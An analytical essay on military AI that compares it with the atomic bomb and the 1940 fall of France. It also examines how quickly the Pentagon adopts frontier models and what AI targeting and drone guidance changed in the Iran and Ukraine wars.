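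Military planners thought they would need about 400 atomic bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). In 1947, President Truman learned that the United States had only a few and that the armed forces lacked teams to assemble them. The stockpile did not pass 400 until 1951, two years after the American nuclear monopoly ended.

The bombs belonged to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, rather than the armed forces, and the agency kept them locked up. General Curtis LeMay recalled that this worried him, in a remark quoted by the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. The same blog reports that by January 1949 the bomber command had more than 120 aircraft that could carry atomic weapons and six assembly teams. So even though the weapon worked the first time, building a force that could use it on a large scale took most of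 the years of the American nuclear monopoly.

Few people knew how small the arsenal was. Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that only a handful of officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. A small arsenal can frighten an opponent who doesn't know its size, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union, which had no bombs, from cutting the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948. The Americans and British flew in supplies instead, and by spring they were bringing in more freight than had arrived by road, rail and water before the blockade, according to University of Birmingham's *Cold War History*. Stalin lifted the blockade on May 12, 1949.

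The American nuclear monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade, and cargo planes defeated it. The bomb may still have helped. Stalin didn't think Berlin was worth risking a war, which probably helps explain why his forces didn't shoot the planes down.

Someone who expects AI to bring domination could fairly object that the United States never tried to dominate the world with the bomb. Its four-year monopoly shows that a monopoly doesn't bring domination automatically, but not what a more ruthless government with 400 bombs in 1947 would have done. The shortage of bombs also has only a loose parallel in AI, because a developer can copy a finished model at once and run as many copies as its chips allow.

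The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The United States then tried to stay ahead with the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and better accuracy. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, concludes that the Soviet Union eventually matched each advance and that the United States never managed to exploit its lead.

Doctrine took longest to develop, and the army needed more than forty years to find out which nuclear missions made sense. The services wanted nuclear weapons for almost every task, and in the mid-1950s a general told Congress that the army needed 151,000 warheads. The army even acquired the Davy Crockett, a launcher that fitted on a jeep and fired a warhead whose lethal radius was reportedly larger than the weapon's range. Many commanders came to think they could never use such weapons, and the army gave up its nuclear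 role in the early 1990s.

### France in 1940

Germany attacked in the west on May 10, 1940, and defeated France, Belgium, the Netherlands and the British forces on the continent in six weeks. It had about as many tanks as France. Doughty counts 2,431 French tanks available for combat on the western front and 2,439 German ones in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* gives France the larger number. The Germans put their tanks into ten armored divisions and used most of them together. France had three armored and three mechanized divisions and 27 separate tank battalions, scattered among eight armies, and lost them a few at a time.

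The German tanks were no better than the French ones. France built 4,300 tanks in the First World War, while Germany built 20, and the French were still ahead in the 1920s (Corum 1994, *A Clash of Military Cultures*). By 1940 the Germans had roughly caught up. The biggest difference on the ground was in communications. Every German tank had a radio, but only France's heavy tanks did. Between 1923 and 1939, France spent 0.15% of its military budget on communications equipment, and it prioritized radios for the Maginot Line, the fortifications on its eastern border.

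The air forces were less evenly matched. Corum judges most French aircraft far inferior to their German counterparts, because France took two to four years longer to develop and field each type. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, considers the two sides about equal in combat power except for Germany's larger air force, but Air & Space Forces Magazine counts about the same number of combat aircraft on each side. So 1940 comes close to a pure case of organization defeating equal technology on the ground, but in the air Germany also had better aircraft.

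France could have organized its tanks as Germany did, and some French officers had been proposing this since the 1920s. The obstacle was partly political. French republicans trusted an army of citizens who would rise to defend their country, and they feared that professional soldiers might attack a neighbor or overthrow the government. In 1934, Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, called for an armored force of 100,000 professionals. Doughty thinks his proposal made matters worse, because anyone who disliked a professional army now had a reason to dislike armored divisions. France formed its first armored division in October 1939, after the war had begun.

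Historians disagree about what decided the campaign. Shuster blames the Allied plan. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, was so sure the Germans would come through central Belgium that he sent his best mobile forces there, including an army he had earlier meant to keep in reserve. The main German attack came farther south, through the Ardennes forest, and cut those forces off. *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (Frieser 2013), an English edition of the official German history, considers both sides' plans sound and the French defeat avoidable, and puts more weight on the speed of command. According to a review at HistoryNet, Frieser found that the Germans had at least 12 times as many trained radio operators and often acted on orders within minutes, while the French usually took two or three days.

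Frieser also disputes the word "blitzkrieg", or lightning war. German officers rarely used it, and most of them expected another long war of attrition. He sees the attack through the Ardennes as a reckless gamble that a decent Allied defence should have stopped. Newland, in *The Germans and the Exercise of Military Power*, agrees that there was no revolutionary doctrine. The army still relied on horses to pull many of its guns and supplies, and it won by adding tanks and aircraft to an old Prussian tradition of fast campaigns.

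HistoryNet's reviewer disagrees, remarking that the campaign Frieser describes, fast, daring and bewildering to the enemy, sounds a lot like blitzkrieg. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* makes a similar objection and treats the German advantage in radios as earned rather than lucky. If Germany won through preparation, a country can hope to do the same with AI by training and reorganizing its forces. If Germany won a gamble against an opponent that made serious mistakes, adopting AI well improves a country's odds but doesn't guarantee success. One campaign can't settle this, but none of these historians attributes the victory to better tanks.

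Even a lead in organization is temporary. In his 2018 article, Horowitz gives the example of Prussia. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its army quickly. Other armies then reorganized to do the same.

### Four tests

The two histories differ on four questions that we can also ask about AI.

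| Question | Atomic bomb | Armored warfare in 1940 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the effect arrive at a threshold? | Yes for the first bomb, though the arsenal took years to build | No, the equipment improved gradually over two decades |
| Can the leader shut others out? | Partly, by controlling uranium and plutonium | No |
| Does it work without reorganizing the user? | Mostly | No |
| How fast can a rival copy it? | Four years for the Soviet Union | Quickly for the equipment, slowly for the organization |

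AI as a whole has not had a threshold so far. Models improve with each release, and METR describes even the recent acceleration as a change in speed. But individual tasks can have a threshold, as the bomb did. A method for breaking a code, for example, is worth little until it works, and the same is true of some kinds of hacking.

A threshold in general capability might also come later, if AI research becomes self-reinforcing. Iskander Rehman, a defense analyst who wrote about the nuclear comparison for the Modern War Institute, doubts that anyone would see it clearly. In 1949, British and American weather planes carried paper filters that caught radioactive dust from the Soviet nuclear test, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence and thinks governments would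 recognize it late and gradually. Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports him, since METR suspected that even the company had been slow to notice how much its research had accelerated.

If rivals can't see that a country has crossed a threshold, they have no reason to back down. Hiroshima showed the world what the bomb could do. A government with a secret superintelligence would have to use or demonstrate it before coercing anyone, and if it demonstrated hacking, the victims would also learn what to repair.

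Schneider asked Horowitz which AI test result would convince him that AI was the next nuclear weapon or stealth bomber. Horowitz replied that anyone looking for the AI nuclear weapon was "missing the point", because a general-purpose technology adds to a country's power both through its direct uses and through the economic growth that pays for armed forces. This is a good reason not to expect a single event to decide the competition, but it doesn't rule out a single use of AI with an effect like the bomb's. Nuclear physics also has many uses, including power stations and cancer treatment, but the bomb changed relations between the great powers far more than the others did.

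A leader can shut others out of AI less easily than out of nuclear weapons, but more easily than out of blitzkrieg. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain, argues in another essay for the Modern War Institute that AI ideas spread much more easily than the means to build a bomb. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons because the materials are scarce and easy to keep from others. AI researchers posted nearly 45,000 papers on the main open preprint server in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, volunteers produced improved versions within weeks. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which combined largely Western techniques and rivaled the best American models.

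Dotterrer is right that nobody can keep the basic methods secret, but his examples come from years when developers published more. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI kept their code-breaking methods to themselves, and Anthropic blacked out much of METR's evidence so that competitors couldn't use it. Dotterrer also accepts that using an idea takes computing power, but thinks governments can't block chips the way they block uranium. He calls American export controls porous and short-lived. In December 2025 the White House did allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, though that was a political choice and a government could make a different one. A leader probably can't stop rivals from getting a decent model. It has a better chance of limiting how many copies they can run and how many experiments they can do, and those limits would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

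Whether an organization has to restructure to benefit from AI depends on what it uses AI for. A code-breaking agency can use a better method within its existing structure, but an infantry brigade is in much the same position as the French army with its tanks. Dotterrer points out that a model that runs well in a Virginia data center is useless to a ship or forward base whose communications the enemy has jammed, unless it also runs on the hardware there. Someone has to adapt it, and the US Army trains officers for this kind of work. But officers in its AI Scholars program have fared worse in promotion than the Army as a whole, because their studies and technical assignments take up the years when they are supposed to be commanding. This looks more like the French army in 1940 than the atomic bomb in 1945, since the Army has the technology and has trained the specialists, but its promotion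 system still favors other careers.

AI also creates a control problem that tanks and nuclear weapons did not. Controlling nuclear weapons means controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. Rehman adds that whoever uses advanced AI must also control the system itself, which might outwit its makers or go wrong when an enemy feeds it false data. An army would have to learn when to overrule its AI, and better models could make this harder because officers would see fewer obvious mistakes.

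Rivals can copy a model faster than they could copy the bomb. Schneider contrasts the roughly three years it took to match the hydrogen bomb with the three months he thinks it takes to follow a model that competitors can distill. Even if it takes six months, that is short compared with the time armies need to reorganize. France had only seven months between forming its first armored division and the German attack, too little time to learn to use such divisions well. So between countries with similar models, differences in organization are likely to outlast differences in models, which favors the comparison with 1940.

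That conclusion holds for AI at its present pace. But AI already helps to build its successors, which tanks and atomic bombs couldn't do. If that help grows, and a shortage of chips keeps followers from using AI in the same way, they might need years instead of months to catch up. AI would then be harder to copy and easier to withhold, which would make the bomb the better comparison.

Even then, AI would differ from nuclear weapons in who owned it. The US government owned the atomic bomb from the beginning, and later arms control depended on each superpower knowing a good deal about both arsenals. Rehman worries that private companies might now make militarily important discoveries without the government's knowledge. A government whose companies led the world in AI would still have to find out what those companies had built and get it into its agencies and armed forces.

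## How long frontier models take to reach armed forces

In May 2026, American military users got a new Google model on the same day as the public. New drones and missiles have often taken ten years or more to arrive. The delay depends mostly on how much of the ordinary buying process a product has to go through, and the Pentagon designed that process for ships, aircraft and missiles.

### The ordinary path

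A purchase starts with a requirement, a document in which a service says what it needs. Until recently, major requirements had to pass a slow joint review called JCIDS, which the Pentagon has abolished. The change saves time but may leave companies less sure what to build, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer.

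The service then needs money. The Pentagon starts planning each budget about two years before it can spend the money, and Congress can change or delay the budget. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a stopgap bill that continues existing programs but doesn't let new ones start. Congress also wants to know in advance what it is paying for, which is difficult with a technology that changes every few months. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, asked a House subcommittee for money and room to experiment, but the subcommittee wanted a line-by-line account.

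Once a program has funding, a contracting office picks a supplier. Software also needs an authorization to operate, which means an official accepts the security risk of running it on a particular network. Testers check that the product works, and the law requires them to test weapons under realistic combat conditions. Engineers connect it to the systems a unit already has, and the unit learns to use it. Some of these steps overlap, and a failed test can send a program back to an earlier one.

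Steckler gives examples of long delays after a contract is signed. The Navy received an urgent request for an uncrewed helicopter in 2011 and signed a contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout in 2012. It flew a year later, but testing and further development continued until 2019, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of the aircraft. THAAD, a missile defense system, took 16 years from its contract in 1992 to its first fielding in 2008. Training adds more time. Operators of the Army's larger drones need at least a year of schooling, though a new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks.

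A simple product can reach armed forces much faster. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. The contract came through a program that the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed up such purchases.

### How far AI moves in one budget cycle

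AI models can change a great deal in two years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest report on public models, estimates that the length of task these models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 6.7 times in two years, growing roughly 100-fold.

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks are in software. The time horizon of the best public models was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. That is a 27-fold increase in 20 months, while a steady doubling every 3.6 months would have given about 47-fold. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but it suggests that the hundredfold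 figure should be treated as an extrapolation.

The result is also sensitive to the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But even an error of up to 10% in either direction would put two-year growth anywhere between 67-fold and 170-fold. At the older long-run pace of one doubling every six to seven months, growth would be only 11- to 16-fold.

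METR (2026) warned in January that doubling a model's time horizon does not double how much work people can hand over to it, because the remaining failures become more complicated and take longer to fix. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR's tests can't measure reliability that high. A model that succeeds half the time can still help a programmer who has automatic tests to catch its mistakes, but a targeting officer usually has no such tests.

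The figure also depends on the kind of work. An earlier METR follow-up found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that a model does by looking at a computer screen. If those horizons are growing equally fast, they are about a year and a half to two years behind. In METR's November tests of judgment, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much army staff work is closer to this kind of judgment than to programming.

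Equal multiples may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to discount some of the early growth, but today's best models are well past the 30-minute mark.

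Even so, two years is a very long time to wait for a particular model. An armed service that writes today's model into its requirement will receive an obsolete one. The delay matters less if the service budgets for a subscription to whatever model is newest when the money arrives.

### The 30-day rule and GenAI.mil

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War tried to make the second kind of purchase normal. Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Seven leading projects, including GenAI.mil, had six months to give a first demonstration, and they could use money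 Congress had already provided instead of waiting for a new budget.

Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", which means accepting AI that might not do what its users intend. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI can lose funding.

The department had already moved quickly with GenAI.mil, which opened 54 days after the order to build it, according to CNAS. Gemini 3.5 Flash later arrived on its release day, well within the 30-day deadline. ChatGPT took much longer. When the portal opened in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and other models would soon follow, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. ChatGPT went live 203 days after OpenAI's announcement in February, and the news site Defense One reports that approval came after months of security testing. The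 delay may not break the 30-day rule, which concerns new models more than new suppliers.

The portal's user numbers are impressive but somewhat inconsistent. A day after the press reported Mazol's total of 1.7 million, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher number for a single week. The two officials were presumably counting different things. Marcuse adds, in an essay for CNAS, that users had processed more than 11 million documents by August. That is six or seven documents per user in eight months, which suggests that many people had tried the portal without making it part of their work. However, people can also use a chatbot without uploading anything.

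Its limits help explain this. The military version of ChatGPT offers chat, files, projects and custom assistants for unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. One suggested use is filling out travel forms. The official who needs four hours on government systems for work that takes 20 minutes at home described that gap nine months after the portal opened. Another official told Vincent that staff may not bring any product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. That rule will raise the number of users, but it may not improve the products.

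### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, over limits on how the armed forces could use Claude, is unusually clear evidence of how fast classified systems can change models. The department labeled the company a security risk on February 27. Less than 24 hours later, the armed forces reportedly used Claude in opening their operations against Iran, so they could not stop using it within a day.

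On September 10, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Palantir's Maven system had switched "months ago". Moving that 90% therefore took at most 195 days. At METR's estimated rate, the time horizon of the best models would have more than tripled in that period.

Most conditions favored the switch. Other vendors wanted the work, the department's leaders wanted it finished, and most users kept doing the same jobs with a different model. Nobody had to write new doctrine or wait for Congress. But the Pentagon had depended on one model for its classified work, which Michael called a mistake regardless of the dispute. A second switch should be quicker now that several vendors are in place. The 90% figure is an estimate by the official in charge of the migration, and the last 10% may be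 the hardest.

It took about 200 days to add a new supplier to an unclassified portal, and about as long to replace one on most classified systems. From only these two cases, half a year or a little more seems a reasonable estimate for bringing in a new supplier's model when the leadership treats it as urgent.

### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler attributes slow adoption to eight barriers, which he studied mainly through autonomous drones. He considers drones among the hardest cases and expects the same problems to be milder for software. The table also shows what his argument implies for software and for a war against an equal opponent.

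| Barrier | Example from drones | For software alone | In a major war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical problems | Object-detection models that fit on small devices do about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Weight and battery limits disappear, but models still make things up | Eases with more money and talent, except for the hardest problems |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as accessories to helicopters | Remains | Gives way once the cost of old methods is obvious |
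| Bureaucratic processes | Separate offices managed one drone's airframe and its munition | Remains, though the Pentagon can waive some rules | Eases early |
| Political obstacles | Congress blocked the retirement of the Global Hawk drone | Remains, including protests by AI companies' employees | Eases first |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says that avoiding Chinese parts makes a drone 100 times as expensive | Much smaller, but data centers and power are scarce | Survives |
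| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout needed six years after its first flight | Cheaper and quicker | Shrinks to a minimum standard |
| Integration | The Shadow drone couldn't fly in weather that Apache helicopters could | Remains | Survives |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to strike | Light, unless the software helps to choose targets | Mostly survives |

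Software has the least trouble with the industrial, testing and oversight barriers. War would leave two of these in place for drones, so it would lower the barriers to software much more than those to hardware. Integration is the only barrier that stays high in both columns. Part of the industrial barrier also remains, because new data centers take years to build. The Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, but Congress had not approved it when Steckler wrote.

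Steckler has seen a promising idea fail because of integration and culture. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander said success rates rose from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairs standard, but it used the aging Shadow drone and expected it to serve the helicopter's crew. The Shadow took too long to launch and gave busy pilots more to do, and some units left it behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the program until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing.

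The Army rewarded units such as Steckler's squadron for continuing to fly the Shadow, so its reports made the program look successful. GenAI.mil's statistics could mislead for a similar reason. Hegseth's strategy ties future funding for AI systems mainly to measures of usage and effect on missions, and usage is much easier to count. Commanders will therefore have a reason to produce high usage figures.

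War may remove less of the cultural barrier than Steckler expects. He notes that Ukrainian leaders doubted the value of small piloted drones until the front line needed them. But he also describes a US warship captain who postponed an AI software update during the fighting with the Houthis in 2024 because of doubts about using it in combat. A commander under fire has good reason to prefer a system the crew already knows. Steckler has in mind a war for national survival, however, and the captain was not fighting one.

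Armed forces may integrate new technology too slowly even when they need it urgently. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently and lost aircraft to pilot error in that time. AI tools don't need runways or spare engines, so this delay is closer to an upper limit for them than a forecast.

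Steckler doesn't want to remove every barrier. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and engine trouble destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Those cuts may get AI to units sooner, but soldiers will stop using it if it fails in the field.

### The case that armed forces are fast

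Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues nearly the opposite in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026). The title is a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, like other "normal" technologies, but make an exception for armed forces. Sullivan thinks the factors that slow adoption in a hospital or a company are weaker in an army, or even speed it up.

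He first argues that armed forces have a stronger incentive than doctors to adopt AI. A doctor who follows an AI's advice and harms a patient may be sued, so it is safer to keep to standard practice. But an officer who ignores a useful technology may face an enemy who has it. Because nobody knows how useful AI will be, armed forces prepare for the worst case by adopting it early.

Armed forces also don't bear all the consequences of their mistakes. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and it could afford for some to fail because taxpayers would pay. Soldiers and civilians suffer the harm when a weapon fails in use. Ukraine invites foreign companies to test products at the front, where they can skip months of waiting for permits. Secrecy also protects bad systems from the lawsuits and press coverage that would expose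 them in civilian life.

Sullivan is convincing about why armed forces buy AI quickly, but most of his American evidence concerns contracts, orders and access, which are better measures of fielding than of adoption. The weak outside pressure that makes it easier to start a program also makes it easier to continue a bad one, even if nobody uses it. The Army could spend a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on the Shadow pairing because it didn't have to earn the money back, and the lack of honest feedback hid the problem.

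Sullivan compares the speed of armed forces with that of hospitals and companies, while Steckler compares it with the pace of AI and with what a real change in fighting would require. The Pentagon can be ahead of most large companies in providing chatbots, as Marcuse claims, and still be far behind someone who pays for a subscription at home.

Most of the remaining disagreement disappears when we separate kinds of use:

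| Use | Time taken | What set the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model from a supplier already on the unclassified portal | Same day | Little, since the contract and installation were in place |
| The portal itself | 54 days from the order | Installing one vendor's existing product |
| New or replacement supplier | About 200 days | Security testing and moving the work |
| Cheap attack drone | Less than a year from contract to combat | Manufacture and simple testing |
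| Uncrewed helicopter or missile defense system | 7 to 16 years from contract to use | Development and testing |
| New way of fighting with helicopters and drones | More than a decade, then abandoned | Culture, integration and an unsuitable drone |

Sullivan's American examples mostly belong in the upper rows and Steckler's in the lower ones. Maven falls in between. More than 100,000 people now use it, according to Harper's September headline, and its operators could change models within months. But the Pentagon began developing it in 2017, years before any model like Claude existed. Frontier models could enter targeting work quickly because people had already spent years connecting the data and getting commanders used to the system.

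A delay of 200 days is about as long as American developers' lead over Chinese ones. If Chinese forces could install a matching model as soon as it appeared, they would have it at about the same time as American forces that had to wait for a new supplier. American forces that already had a supplier would keep nearly the whole lead. In the lower rows, a few months' lead in models makes little difference, because armed forces need years to use either side's model well.

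## What AI has changed in recent wars

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and American commanders used Maven, Palantir's targeting system, to help choose what to hit. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nine months later, the war still had no clear winner, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

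### How Maven finds targets

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven is used to find and strike targets. Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target, and analysts check the labels. These models are an older and narrower kind of AI that recognizes particular objects in images. The operator picks a target, compares the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft and weapon that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

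Before Maven, staff did this work on eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Claude was not yet part of the system, so frontier models did not contribute to that result.

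Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic in November 2024. Language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections, and draft possible courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how operators could also ask for a list of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and get a new list within minutes of the damage reports. Air Force Times reports that Claude also drafted a legal justification for each strike. Maven no longer depends on one developer's model, since xAI's Grok now runs on it too, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

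Steckler cites a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official's figures for how many targets the armed forces could process in a day. The table lists them beside the number of targets American forces struck.

| | Targets per day |
| --- | --- |
| Processed before computer vision | Under 100 |
| Processed with computer vision | 1,000 |
| Processed with computer vision and Claude | 5,000 |
| Struck on the first day of the war | More than 1,000 |
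| Struck on average over the first 38 days | About 340 |

The claim of a fivefold gain from Claude comes from one anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, according to CSIS. Even if the claim is right, American forces struck far fewer targets on an average day than computer vision alone could process. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Something other than target processing must have limited the number of strikes, most likely the supply of aircraft, munitions and targets worth hitting. By July, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted". Claude may still have saved staff time or helped them choose better targets, but strike counts don't measure either benefit.

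Fast software also contributed less to the first day's strikes than it seems. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts their pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion, so American forces could already strike hundreds of targets a day in 2003, without Maven. American forces also prepare target lists long before a war starts.

Some benefits were unrelated to the number of strikes, such as faster warnings to aircrews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* quotes the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with cutting the time to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

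### More than 13,000 targets without a victory

The White House says American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air defense targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Cooper says the forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. But Turse (2026) concluded in June, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, that Trump had achieved none of the war's stated goals. In late November, with Khamenei's son in charge, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

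Both accounts can be partly true, because a country can lose most of its radars and still refuse to give in. Steckler compares the campaign to Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a poor measure of success. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defense analyst John Arquilla (2026) argues that bombing once again failed to win a war by itself, even with AI's help.

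If Arquilla is right, a better model would probably not have changed the outcome. The campaign also fits Weisiger's argument that winning battles may not bring the political result a government wants, and Iran held out without nuclear weapons. But we can't tell how the campaign would have gone without Maven, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well the system performed.

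### Civilian deaths in Minab and Gaza

On the first morning of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, also counts at least 157. Some reports give higher numbers.

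Most accounts agree that the mistake began with American records that still listed the building as military, though it had only once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next to it. The New York Times (2026) reported that Central Command officers worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that colleagues missed the note and that the intelligence systems involved did not exchange data. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said senior officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

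AI's role is less clear. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, Maven recommended the site for attack, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that the military's specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame the people who compiled the target lists before the war and think AI would have been unlikely to make this error. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.

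These accounts could all be largely right. People may have left a wrong record in a database, Maven may have turned it into a recommendation, and an officer may then have approved it. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike. None of these accounts establishes whether Claude or an older part of Maven handled the target, or whether a slower review would have caught the mistake.

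Arquilla calculates that 500 strikes a day leave under three minutes to consider each target. This assumes that one team handles every target in turn. Many teams work at once, so the real time could be much longer. But Bloomberg's sources said that work on proposed target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. A more capable model could have caught the mistake only if someone had connected it to sources that showed the school and asked it to check.

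Israel had already used AI to lengthen its target lists in Gaza. According to Sullivan, the systems Lavender and the Gospel helped its forces go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Outsiders don't know how accurate the systems were. Sullivan also points out that the law requires forces to weigh expected civilian harm separately for each strike, so a longer list can lead to many more civilian deaths even if every strike is legal.

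### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the AI that matters most at the front is small and cheap. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed systems a year, mostly first-person-view drones that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone nears its target, but a drone with terminal guidance software can finish the flight without it. The pilot selects a target on the video while the link still works, and the software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers toward it.

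Shashank Joshi, the Economist's defense editor, told ChinaTalk that AI guidance systems usually steer drones over the last few hundred meters, and in some cases up to two kilometers, which is beyond the range of local jammers. According to a March 2025 CSIS report cited by Steckler, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Joshi heard that average pilots hit their targets 15–20% of the time and elite pilots up to 75%, while guided drones hit more than 80% of the time after about 30 minutes of training. He attributes the figure for guided drones to the organizations building the systems, which have a reason to overstate it. Steckler adds that the strikes remain imprecise, so a drone that reaches its target may not destroy anything.

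The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. If a $500 drone reaches its target 15% of the time, each arrival costs about $3,300. If adding the module raises that rate to 75%, the drone costs $800 but each arrival costs about $1,070. At these rates, the module pays for itself on any drone that costs more than $75.

A frontier model would be little use for this job. The jamming that makes guidance necessary also cuts the drone off from any data center, so the model has to run on board. A small drone can't carry the computer and battery a large model needs, and the smaller reasoning models that would fit take too long to decide. Each flight would also destroy expensive hardware.

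Cheap guidance is also hard to keep from an enemy. Investigators have found Nvidia's small Jetson computers in both Ukrainian and Russian drones, though Russia has to buy them through gray-market suppliers. Some units avoid jamming without AI by controlling drones through long fiber-optic cables. American weapons have had terminal guidance for decades, and the main change in Ukraine is that it now costs a few hundred dollars.

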